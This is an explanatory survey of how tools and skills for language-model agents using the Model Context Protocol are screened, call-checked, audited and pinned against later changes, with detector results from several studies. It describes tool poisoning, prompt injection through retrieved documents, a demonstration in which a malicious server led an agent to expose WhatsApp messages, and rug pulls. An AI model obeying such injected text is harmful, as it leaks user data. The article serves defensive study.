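# Screening and auditing the tools that language-model agents use

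## How agents call tools and where a check can be placed

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, lets the model choose an action, and carries out that action through a tool. A tool is a function that can look something up, send a message, change a file or run a command. A harmful tool, a hijacked agent or an error can therefore leak passwords or delete data. People who run agents try to prevent this by screening tools before installing them and individual calls before the calls run. They also keep records to search afterwards.

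Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools that separate programs offer. Anthropic released it in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of third-party MCP servers at over 20,000 by the middle of 2026. When the project released the current version of the standard that July, its main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the company's directory lists over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day.

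### One call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. The client is a component that connects the host to a server, and the host creates one for each server.

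Take a harmless weather tool. A developer writes an MCP server that contains it and publishes the server as a package, and a user installs the package and connects it to a host. The client then asks the server for its list of tools. The server replies with a tool definition, which looks roughly like this (a cut-down version of the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the standard that covers tools):

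```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report the current weather for a place",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "location": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The description is ordinary prose, and the model relies on it to decide when the tool is useful. The input schema is also machine-readable and requires one argument, a text string called "location". The host gathers the definitions from all its connected servers into a single registry that the model can read.

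Now the user asks about the weather in York, and the model writes a tool call:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "York" }
  }
}
```

At this stage, the call is only a request that the client has yet to send to the server. Once it arrives, the server runs its code and returns a result, such as the text "12 °C, light rain", with a flag showing whether an error occurred. The host adds the result to the model's input, and the model either answers the user or writes another call. If logging is on, the session produces a trace, which is an ordered record of its calls, arguments and results and, in some systems, operating-system events.

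Agents also gain abilities from skills, which are installable packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and free-text instructions. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill (about 100 tokens per skill). It reads the full instructions only when it activates the skill, and scripts or reference documents only when a task needs them. A reviewer has to read the whole folder to know what a skill can do, because the name and description are only a small part of it. The format's own validator helps little with this, because it checks the header and the naming rules but not the instructions.

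### Where the checks sit

Admission screening takes place before the agent may use a tool or skill. The reviewer has the definition and, for a package that runs locally, the code. A remote server's code stays on somebody else's machine. At this point the reviewer can run pattern scanners or try the tool in a closed environment. Admission screening examines the tool only as it was on one day, so it misses later changes. MCP allows a server's tool list to change over time and recommends, but does not require, that the server notify clients. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that an already trusted server can often change what it does or what data it reaches without new approval.

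Call screening happens after the model writes a call and before the call runs. A check in the host can compare the call with the tool's schema and with what the user asked for. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the host responsible for security policy and consent, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Call firewalls automate the decision. Some run outside the host, in a gateway between client and server. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier by putting the tool's name in the header of each web request, so the gateway can allow or refuse the call without opening the message. A check can also examine the result the tool returns. The tool has acted by then, but a filter can still remove hostile text before the model makes its next decision. The NSA advises treating every output as untrusted input to the next step.

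An audit after the call examines the trace. It can't stop the call, but the auditor can see a whole session at once, including effects that nobody could have known about beforehand. It also depends on someone having kept the trace. The Model Context Protocol only recommends that clients log tool use, and the NSA found that many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data.

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP system into six layers by owner: the model provider, the host application, the client software, the server, the network, and the registries and supply chain through which tools reach users. It assigns each of 49 attacks a primary defence layer, the earliest point where somebody has enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer that limits the damage if prevention fails. For a tool that turns malicious after approval,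 the primary layer is the registry and the approval step. Checks there cover only static information, so the host has to serve as the secondary layer and catch the change when the tool runs.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues then rated 13 existing defences by the share of each layer's attacks that they could plausibly address. The best defence covers all the registry attacks, but none covers more than 38% of the host attacks, and at least ten cover no network attacks. The team concludes that defences cluster where tools are easiest to inspect. That seems roughly right, but the percentages are judgements about the defences' designs, since nobody ran the defences against the attacks. The network layer also has so few attacks that each one changes a score by 25 points.

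### Four sources of harm

Where a check can reveal a problem depends on where the fault lies. The most direct evidence comes from King and colleagues, who recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with planted attacks. For each session, they kept application records (the tool definitions, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript) and records of operating-system events, such as opened files and network connections. They then measured how well ten detectors could identify the attacks using either kind of record alone or both together. The scores below are AUROC averages over the ten detectors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

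**A tool with harmful code.** The weather tool's code also copies a file of passwords, but its definition is accurate and the call looks exactly like the one above, so call screening can't detect the problem. Admission screening can find it if the reviewer has the code, and operating-system events can reveal it once the code runs. When a tool quietly leaked credentials through a log, detectors scored 0.586 on application records, not much better than guessing, and 0.976 on operating-system events.

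**A tool with a misleading definition.** Prompt injection is text placed in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction, and tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition. A poisoned tool can do harm without ever running, because its description can change how the model uses another tool. The NSA describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server, and the malicious server's descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. Admission screening can detect a poisoned definition, but this server showed a harmless description at installation and swapped it after the second use. Detecting the attack then requires checking the definition again or catching the resulting call. In tests by King and colleagues, detectors of instructions hidden in tool metadata performed about equally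 with application records (0.783) and operating-system events (0.756), and reached 0.902 with both.

**An honest tool used by a hijacked agent.** The injected text arrives in a web page, document or email that the agent reads during its work. Admission screening finds nothing wrong with the tool because the tool is sound. Call screening can detect that a call does not fit the user's request, and an audit can trace the call back to the text that prompted it. For attacks through retrieved documents, the scores were 0.906 on application records and 0.703 on operating-system events, the reverse of the pattern for the password thief. These attacks work entirely through text and cause little unusual activity in the operating system.

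**The model can make an honest mistake** without any attacker being involved. It may write a malformed call, meaning one that breaks the tool's schema or that fits the schema but has wrong or invented values. If the model leaves out the location, a schema check rejects the call. If it writes "New York" for a user who asked about York, the schema check passes, and only a check with access to the user's request can detect the error. Some mistakes begin with a malformed task, meaning a request that is incomplete, contradictory or impossible with the tools available. MCP lets servers report bad values, such as a departure date in the past, as text that the model can read and use to try again. An auditor with both the request and the call can find such mistakes later, but operating-system events alone don't show whether the city was the right one.

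These scores come from tests in which every attack type also appeared in the training data. They are good evidence of which record contains traces of which attack, but weaker evidence of how well a detector would handle a new type of attack. The four sources also leave out users who deliberately ask for harm, whom King and colleagues include in their recordings.

### "Signature" and "behaviour profile"

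Writers on this subject use "signature" for three unrelated things. A detection signature is a fixed pattern, such as a text expression or a code rule, that marks a known kind of attack. A publisher signature is a cryptographic proof of who released a file and that it has not changed since. It is not evidence that the file is safe, because a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful tool. The NSA recommends cryptographic signatures for individual MCP messages too, so that the recipient can detect tampering. A function signature is the set of inputs that a function expects, which for an MCP tool means the input schema. A weather tool that steals passwords could carry a valid publisher signature, match no detection signature, and receive only calls that fit its function signature.

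"Behaviour profile" is similarly ambiguous. A profile describes what a tool or agent does, and a checker uses it to judge new behaviour. A normal profile records ordinary activity, and the checker flags departures from it. For the weather tool, it might contain connections to one weather service and no reading of personal files. An adversarial profile records what attacks look like, such as opening a credentials file and then sending data to an outside address, and the checker flags behaviour that resembles them. Using a normal profile can catch an attack nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless behaviour that is new. An adversarial profile produces fewer false alarms but tends to miss attacks its makers did not anticipate.

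### How to read the measurements

Recall is the share of real attacks that a check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks. A result on skills shows why one of these numbers is not enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, pooled public collections into a test set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. Their strongest text classifier, tested on skills from collections it had not trained on, had a recall of 95.6% and a false-positive rate of 62.4%. Applied to 1,000 skills of each kind, those rates give these counts:

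| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 956 | 44 | 1,000 |
| Harmless skills | 624 | 376 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 1,580 skills, of which 956 are malicious, so its precision is about 61%. Its recall is excellent, but recall alone is not enough to judge a check, because flagging every skill would give a recall of 100%. Precision also falls as malicious skills become rarer among those screened.

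Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.976 means the detector ranks about 98 of every 100 such pairs correctly, but it does not indicate how many false alarms the operator will get at the chosen threshold.

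Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal despite the defence. It can be low even when the check's recall is low, because an attack that the check misses may still fail if the model ignores the injected text. A low rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate without the defence.

All of these measures depend on what the researchers count as an attack. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the planted attack took effect. They then rescored seven of their detectors, also counting as malicious the sessions in which the attack was present but had no effect, including those where the agent never touched the poisoned material. AUROC fell by 0.081 to 0.179.

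## Matching tool descriptions and code against known patterns

Most admission screening starts with a scanner, a program that compares a tool's description and code with a list of detection signatures without running the tool. Scanning takes so little computing that marketplaces scan almost everything they list. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared three sites that distribute skills. ClawHub reported 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. The sites have many skills in common, so differences between the scanners probably explain much of the spread.

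### A scan from start to finish

Take the weather tool again, in a version whose code also reads a file of passwords and sends it to an outside address.

The scanner first collects the tool definitions or code it will check. It can connect to the MCP server as an ordinary client and ask for the definitions, which contain no code. An early scanner, mcp-scan, which Invariant Labs released and Snyk now maintains as agent-scan, worked mainly from these definitions. It had to start the server to get them, and *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that any harmful startup code would run before the scan finished. Cisco's open-source MCP Scanner can work from definitions alone, but also analyses the source code when the operator has it. For skills, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* accepts a folder, a zip file or a code repository and reads every file inside.

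Even with the source code, a scanner has to work out which function runs when the model calls a tool, and developers register tools in many ways. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the research scanner SCAN-MCP on 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. The scanner could not identify the function behind 10.7% of the tools, so the analysis left them out.

Most text rules are regular expressions, a compact notation for describing a set of strings. Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, give the example `\.ssh/`, which matches any text containing the name of the folder where many computers keep login keys. Their scanner has seven such detectors, which cover sensitive file paths, database commands, shell commands, common injection phrases, a tag that can enclose hidden instructions, signs that one tool is imitating another, and references to servers outside an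 approved list. SkillSpector also has rules for invisible characters and for letters that only look like ordinary ones. Some scanners, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, also use YARA, a rule language from malware analysis in which a rule can require several strings to occur together.

To apply code rules, the scanner parses the source into a syntax tree, which distinguishes a call to a function from a comment that mentions it, and searches the tree for risky calls, such as those that start another program. With taint tracking, the scanner also marks data from a sensitive source, follows it through the program's variables, and reports a finding if it reaches a risky destination. In the weather tool, the scanner would mark the contents of the password file and follow them into a network request. SkillSpector rates a flow from a file to the network as high severity and a flow of credentials to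 the network as critical. It also compares a skill's declared permissions with what its code can do, and checks the skill's dependencies against OSV.dev, a public database of known vulnerabilities.

Rules can't settle every case. For example, a rule about network requests can't distinguish a legitimate email tool from one that also copies every message to a stranger, because both have to send data to a server. Cisco mentions a real compromise of this sort. Its scanner traces the data flows and gives them, with the tool's documentation, to a language model that checks whether they match. Cisco says this would have caught the email tool, but its announcement gives no detection rates. SkillSpector has an optional language-model stage with a similar purpose. In MCP-Guard, the model labels a description safe, unsafe or unsure, and the scanner uses a trained text classifier's score when the label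 is unsure.

Finally, SkillSpector grades the skill. It adds 50 points for each critical issue, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A score up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install". Starting another program from a Python script is a high-severity issue, so a skill with one such call and no other issues scores 32.5 and gets "caution", whatever the other program does. The rule set has grown from the 64 patterns in 16 categories listed on NVIDIA's project page to 68 in 17 in its newer guide, *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*.

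### What patterns do well, and what the later stages add

Xing and colleagues measured how much each stage of MCP-Guard contributes. They held out a fifth of their examples for testing. Judging from their percentages, this test set contained 432 attacks and 621 harmless tool descriptions. The table gives the corresponding counts for each stage and for mcp-scan on the same examples.

| Stages used | Attacks caught (of 432) | False alarms (of 621) | Average time |
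|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 168 | 4 | 1.8 ms |
| Patterns and trained classifier | 406 | 17 | 49 ms |
| Patterns, classifier and GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 40 | 506 ms |
| mcp-scan | 370 | 1 | 613 ms |

The patterns alone catch 39% of the attacks. When the team tested six of the detectors separately, each on the attack it was written for, average recall was 98.6%, but the full test includes attacks that no rule covers. A match at this stage leads to immediate rejection, so the team also gave up some recall by tightening the keywords until there were hardly any false alarms. They left the remaining attacks to the later stages.

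The classifier then finds most of the attacks that the patterns missed. Adding the language model catches 24 more attacks but also produces 23 more false alarms, even though Xing and colleagues present this stage as a way to keep false alarms down. All these figures are probably too favorable. The classifier was trained on the other four fifths of the same collection, and GPT-4 wrote many of the attacks, so the test examples resemble the training examples more than a new attack would.

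Pattern matching is fast, and the same rules applied to the same file always give the same result, so a developer can rerun the scan after each change and know that a new finding comes from that change. A match is also easy to explain. SkillSpector's sample report flags line 23 of a script for collecting the computer's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, and line 45 for sending data to an outside address. A reviewer can quickly check both lines. When a new attack becomes known, the maintainer can add a rule without retraining a model.

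A text rule matches specific wording, so it can miss the same instruction written another way, even though the model responds to the meaning. NVIDIA warns that SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English and can't read text in images or analyse compiled or encrypted files.

The scan also cannot detect harm that appears only afterward, whether from the tool's behavior when it runs or from a change to its definition. Detecting that harm requires running the tool in a closed environment or checking it again.

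Code rules also need a parser and a list of risky functions for each programming language. SkillSpector's rules for dangerous calls list Python functions. Of the servers that Zha and colleagues collected, 44% contain Python and 57% contain TypeScript, so a scanner that parsed only Python could detect little in a large share of them.

Pattern matching can also miss harmful combinations of tools. A tool that writes files and one that runs commands may each be reasonable alone but together allow something that neither allows by itself. No line of code connects the two tools, because the model decides at run time to call one after the other. SCAN-MCP uses a language model to check, for every pair of tools on a server, whether the output or effect of one could feed the other. In a sample of 100 servers, Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 harmful combinations. When they repeated the tests with only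 the last tool in each sequence, the harmful effect appeared in none of the 19. Semgrep, a widely used rule-based code scanner, reported none of the combinations.

### How scanners did on 9,740 skills

Wang and colleagues assembled MaliciousSkillBench, a collection that allows a direct comparison of skill scanners. They started from 13 public sources, 11 of which supplied usable malicious skills. Removing duplicates reduced the malicious records from 8,414 to 7,539. The team also excluded 34 skills that were labeled malicious in one source and harmless in another. The final collection contains 9,740 skills.

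About two thirds of the malicious skills come with usable labels for the type of attack. Of these, 67% deliver or execute code, 34% manipulate the agent's instructions, goals or memory, and 20% abuse privileges or tools. (One skill can belong to several groups.)

Wang and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on part of the collection. The best one counts the words in a skill's main instruction file, gives extra weight to words that are rare in the collection, and learns which words go with malicious skills. They scored it by macro-F1. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a single number:

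F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding malicious skills and one for recognising harmless ones, so a detector can't score well by getting only the larger group right.

The result depended heavily on how the team chose the test skills. With a random split, the classifier scored 0.932. Many malicious skills are variants of a common template, so the team also tried putting each family of variants entirely in training or entirely in the test set, and the score fell to 0.916. When they tested the classifier on skills from three sources excluded entirely from training, the score fell to 0.665.

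Nearly all of that last drop comes from false alarms. On the unseen sources, the classifier still caught 802 of 839 malicious skills, but it also flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones (62.4%), compared with about one in ten under the random split. It had apparently learned what harmless skills look like in its training sources and flagged skills written in an unfamiliar style. Balancing the training data lowered the false-positive rate on unseen sources to 43.3%, which is still far too high for most uses.

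The team ran three existing scanners on the same unseen sources:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.665 |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.308 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 0.349 |
| SkillSpector, language model off | 0% | 0.55% | 0.281 |

Cisco's skill scanner (a separate product from its MCP Scanner) and SkillSpector raised few false alarms, mainly because they flagged hardly anything. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so on this test its flags were, if anything, evidence that a skill was harmless. One of the unseen sources is a test collection from the SkillFortify project, and including it raised SkillFortify's score. Without that source, its macro-F1 drops to 0.254.

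The zero is strong evidence about fixed text rules applied to instructions like those tested, but it doesn't show how SkillSpector would perform in a full scan of a whole package. Each scanner received only the main instruction text, so SkillSpector's rules for scripts had no scripts to examine, and its language-model stage was off. Most of the 839 malicious skills also come from a single source, SkillHarm, whose makers inserted the harm into existing skills.

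### The same scanner on two tests, and five scanners on the same skills

A scanner's detection rate can vary widely between tests. mcp-scan caught 370 of the 432 attacks that Xing and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious MCP servers in 2025, ten for each of 12 attack categories, and mcp-scan caught four. The location of the attacks explains much of the gap. Xing and colleagues put theirs in the fields of tool definitions, which mcp-scan was built to read. Zhao and colleagues spread theirs across launch commands, startup code, tool code, tool outputs and other parts of the server, and the four servers that mcp-scan caught all had poisoned tool descriptions.

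Zhao and colleagues also tried AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent that uses a language model to read configuration files and source code. It reliably found harmful launch commands and injected code but did worse on subtly misleading text. A scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, and the results varied from run to run. The scanner ran on GPT-4o, so the detection rates apply to scanners from 2025 and may not hold for a current model.

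Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. The site displays results from three of them (Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket). The other two were Cisco's skill scanner and an analysis the team built on GPT-5.3.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
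| All five | 33 |

Of the 8,402 skills with at least one flag, 72% had only one. GPT-5.3 flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged, compared with 27% of Skills.sh skills overall, so a flag from Cisco's scanner apparently made a flag from GPT-5.3 only slightly more likely.

Scanners can disagree about a skill and still both be right, since one may look for outdated packages and another for hidden instructions. Someone has to check the alerts by hand to find out whether they are correct. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) did this for MCP servers in *Rethinking MCP Security*. They collected 64,611 distinct servers in a dataset called MCPZoo and got more than 37,000 of them running for testing. Existing scanners rate 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in the sample the team checked were correct. The scanners also contradicted one another on these servers.

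### Why harmless files set off alarms

Pattern scanners can mistake ordinary tool descriptions for prompt injection because both tell the model what to do. Cankurt's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* examined 33 MCP servers and reviewed the 27 matches that a pattern scanner produced across 433 tools. Six were real concerns. Eight of the others were "prompt injection" alerts, all triggered by descriptions that told the model to call a certain function first. These descriptions were ordinary guidance about the order of steps, but they matched because the rule looks for commands to the model.

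Nine more matches came from one server for controlling a web browser. It takes screenshots, runs JavaScript and opens pages. An attacker could use these functions, but people install the server for them.

Pattern matching can wrongly flag security software, because that software often contains the text of the attacks it defends against. NorthEcho, a small developer blog, reports a scan of 1,139 MCP servers that produced seven alerts for tool poisoning, all of them false. Two of the flagged servers were security tools whose rule descriptions quoted the attack phrase they search for. Another alert came from a test file for a defence against tool poisoning. A skill that quotes an injected instruction to warn an agent against it also contains the exact string that the rule matches.

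SpiderRating published accuracy figures for its scanner's three worst rules. Only 2.7% of alerts for passwords written into code were correct, as were 1.2% of alerts for prompt injection and 0.5% of those for data theft. SpiderRating is a small operator describing its own tool, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other scanners, but it had little reason to understate its accuracy.

Code rules also raise false alarms. In the study by Zha and colleagues, Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that were unreachable or that the surrounding code kept within safe limits. Among the checks based on language models, AI-Infra-Guard treated ordinary error messages as leaks, and Cisco's MCP Scanner misclassified the normal use of an access key.

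The missing information is often the project's purpose. A skill that logs in to a server and uploads files looks alarming by itself but ordinary inside a project for publishing websites. To test how much this matters, Holzbauer and colleagues drew a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged as serious, then had a language model compare each skill with the documentation and code of the GitHub project around it. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two people independently reviewed 18 of the projects and judged all of them harmless.

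Even when two scanners flagged the same skill, it usually appeared to be a false alarm, though nobody knows how many skills in the sample were malicious. The model read only short extracts of each project (up to three files, 100 lines each), and an attacker could build a respectable-looking project around a harmful skill. The check cost only about one cent per skill.

Sites can produce more false alarms if they mark a whole repository as malicious when any one of its skills is flagged. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills had a flag from at least one scanner. Under this rule, 46% of all repositories would count as malicious, as would 61% of those with more than 1,000 installs. Popular repositories tend to contain many skills, and each skill is another chance for a false alarm.

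### From a suspicion to a confirmed finding

Part of the confusion over these numbers comes from using the same name for different things. In SCAN-MCP, Zha and colleagues distinguish three levels. A candidate is a path through the code that could plausibly lead from untrusted input to a harmful action. A reported finding is a candidate for which a language model has written out the steps of an attack and the visible effect it should have, such as a new file. A finding is confirmed when a person has carried out those steps in an isolated virtual machine and seen the effect.

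Across the whole collection, SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reported findings. That is not a count of vulnerabilities. To see how many would hold up, the team drew a sample of 100 servers and tried to confirm every report on it, both from SCAN-MCP and from four other methods:

| Method | Reported | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
| Language model reading the raw code | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
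| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

SCAN-MCP does best here, apparently because its filters require evidence from the code. In the team's experiments without those filters, it produced 519 reports, of which 168 were real. The filters removed 325 unconfirmed reports, but also 44 reports of genuine flaws. Some loss of that kind is hard to avoid, and its overall size can't be measured because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these servers. AI-Infra-Guard alone found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP had not reported.

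The comparison is a little unfair to Cisco. Zha and colleagues assumed the servers were honest and looked for flaws that an outsider could exploit, while Cisco's scanner, in the mode they used, checks whether a tool does something that its description conceals. That check isn't designed to find careless bugs in honest servers. SCAN-MCP's 82.7% also does not measure how well it would detect the weather tool that steals passwords. Some of the reports that the team could not confirm may also be real, since a few tests needed accounts or storage services that were unavailable.

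The number of flagged vulnerabilities can shrink sharply before any person reviews them. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes an agent based on Google's Gemini that flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers. A second agent using the same model removed obvious fabrications and kept just over 15,000, or more than 85%. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 of those to an agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438, or 19%.

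### What an operator can infer from a result

How much a scan should change someone's mind depends on how often the scanner flags malicious items compared with harmless ones. Suppose that one skill in 100 is malicious, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the scanners perform as they did on the unseen sources in MaliciousSkillBench. The chance that a particular skill is malicious then changes as follows:

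| Detector | Before the scan | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 1% | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 1% | 0.99% | 2.2% |
| SkillFortify | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| SkillSpector, language model off | 1% | 1.0% | 0% |

A clean result from Cisco's skill scanner or SkillSpector leaves the operator about where they started, because these scanners would have passed nearly all the malicious skills as well. A clean result from the classifier is worth much more, but only about 38% of harmless skills ever get one. After a flag from any of the four, the skill is still very probably harmless. (The 0% in the last row rests on three false alarms and no correct ones, so it shouldn't reassure anybody.)

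These averages hide large differences between rules. A match with the code of a known piece of malware, or a traced path from a password file to an outside address, deserves more weight than a description that contains the word "must". The operator therefore learns more from seeing which rule matched, and in which file and line, than from the overall grade. NVIDIA's guide advises removing hidden instructions, updating a vulnerable package or documenting why it is acceptable, and rewriting either the description or the code where the two disagree. For critical and high-severity findings, it advises blocking the release until someone has fixed the problem or formally accepted the risk.

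It helps to know what a scanner read before relying on a clean result. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, observes that many dashboards show the same green mark for "looked and found nothing" and "never looked". Schipper's index of 74,101 MCP servers labels 1,944 of them "insufficient evidence" because nobody had analysed their source code, though they would otherwise have received a good grade. The same caution applies to a scan that ran with its language-model stage off, or that covered the instructions but not the scripts.

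A clean result also covers only the version of the tool that was checked. The servers in the index together averaged 3,657 new releases a day during the 30 days before Schipper collected these figures in September 2026.

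## Detecting tools that change after approval

An attacker can get a harmless tool approved and later swap in a harmful version under the same name. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists what can change: the tool's description, the server's address, the code behind an unchanged description, and the outside packages the code relies on. Skills add another risk, because their instructions can send the agent to a web page somebody else controls.

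Most changes to approved tools are harmless. Developers fix bugs, reword descriptions and switch hosting companies. But an attack can look just like one of these changes from the outside.

### How often tools change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole official MCP registry as of August 2026, including 21,643 servers and their version histories. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the content or destination behind them changed. Most of these servers had only reworded their descriptions, but 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host, and MCP does not notify users who have already installed a server when it moves. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can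 distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of descriptions and 11.9% of full entries changed within 30 days. These figures are much lower than Kraishan's, mainly because they include servers that never published a second version and cover one month, whereas Kraishan's history goes back eleven months. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes.

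Re-checking only the servers that change most takes less work, but it performed poorly in Bharti's test. Re-checking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by. Bharti recommends re-checking a description whenever its text changes and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue.

Both studies cover the registry's entries, which have descriptions of at most 100 characters. The registry does not store the tool definitions that the model reads, so measuring how often those change requires connecting to the servers.

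Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, checked servers on the public internet for tools that change. Padilla's scanner, Corvus, requests a server's list of tools and records each tool's name and a hash of its schema (a short code computed from the text). It requests the list again 30 seconds later, or after calling one of the tools. If the lists differ and the server has sent no notice of a change, Corvus reports a rug pull.

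Padilla tested 414 servers in July 2026 but gives no separate count of changed definitions. The closest figure is for all tool poisoning, which Corvus reported on 47 servers (11.4%). That total also includes hostile text in definitions that never changed, so Corvus caught at most 47 servers changing their definitions.

The true number of servers that change their definitions could be higher, because 30 seconds is a short window and comparing names and schemas can miss a reworded description. Comparing over days would be difficult because 193 of the 464 servers that answered on July 21 no longer did three days later.

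### Pinning the approved definition

A client can detect changed definitions by pinning them. This relies on hashes, because changing even one character of a text gives a different hash. For the weather tool, pinning works like this:

1. The client fetches the tool definition, and a person reads and approves it.
2. The client puts the definition into a standard form, for example with its fields in a fixed order, and stores the hash.
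3. At each later connection, the client fetches the definition again, computes its hash in the same way and compares the two.
4. If the hashes match, the tool works as before. If they differ, the client blocks the tool and asks for approval of the new definition.

If the server adds "Always call this tool first" to the description, the tool's name and input schema stay the same but the hash of the definition changes, so the client asks for approval again. The standard form matters because trivial differences also change a hash. One of Bharti's checks compared stored hashes of text without surrounding spaces with new hashes of the raw text, and falsely reported changes in 34 of 781 descriptions.

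MCP does not require clients to do any of this. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the user consents to a tool's name, and the server can then change everything else about the tool. Other software has guarded against such changes for years. Package managers pin the hashes of the packages they install, and phones ask the user again when an app update requests new permissions.

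An early implementation for MCP is mcp-context-protector, which the security company Trail of Bits released as a beta in July 2025. According to Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), it runs as a wrapper between the host and the server without requiring changes to either. At first, it blocks everything the server offers, including tool descriptions, from reaching the host. The user reviews the server's general instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions in a separate command-line program, which also makes hidden terminal control characters visible. Once the user approves this configuration, the wrapper saves it in a local database.

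If the server later adds a tool or changes a tool's description or parameters, the wrapper withholds that tool and leaves the others available. If the server's general instructions change, the wrapper blocks the whole server. In both cases, the new text can't reach the model until a person approves it. In July 2026, Trail of Bits' page *Model Context Protocol* still offered the wrapper, with the same pinning and manual approval.

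Some general developer toolkits also support pinning. A listing on the package-inspection site Socket shows that Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building agents, contains code that hashes tool definitions to detect whether a server later changes them. A developer can also copy the definitions into the agent's own code, where they stay fixed until somebody edits them. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* presents a program that generates such copies, and notes that an unexpected change can raise costs or lower quality even if nobody is malicious. The database company DataStax keeps pinned definitions in a lock file alongside its code. An automatic check fails when a definition no longer matches the file, and deliberate changes go through code review, where the reviewer can see which definitions are different.

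Pinning only helps if somebody reads the new definition carefully. Trail of Bits warns that users who get frequent approval requests will start to miss signs of malice or turn the protection off, and suggests that organisations leave fast-changing servers to security engineers.

The first approved version may also contain a poisoned description. If the reviewer and the pattern scanner both miss it, the client stores the description's hash and accepts the same description at every later connection.

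### What a publisher signature proves

The publisher signs a release with a private key that nobody else should have, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the release came from the publisher and has not changed since it was signed, but not that its code is safe.

A host can pin the publisher's key instead of the hash of one release. It then accepts every later release with a valid signature, so routine updates install without a new approval. The signature check protects against a third party who tampers with the download, but not against a publisher who turns dishonest or an attacker who gains control of the publisher's release process.

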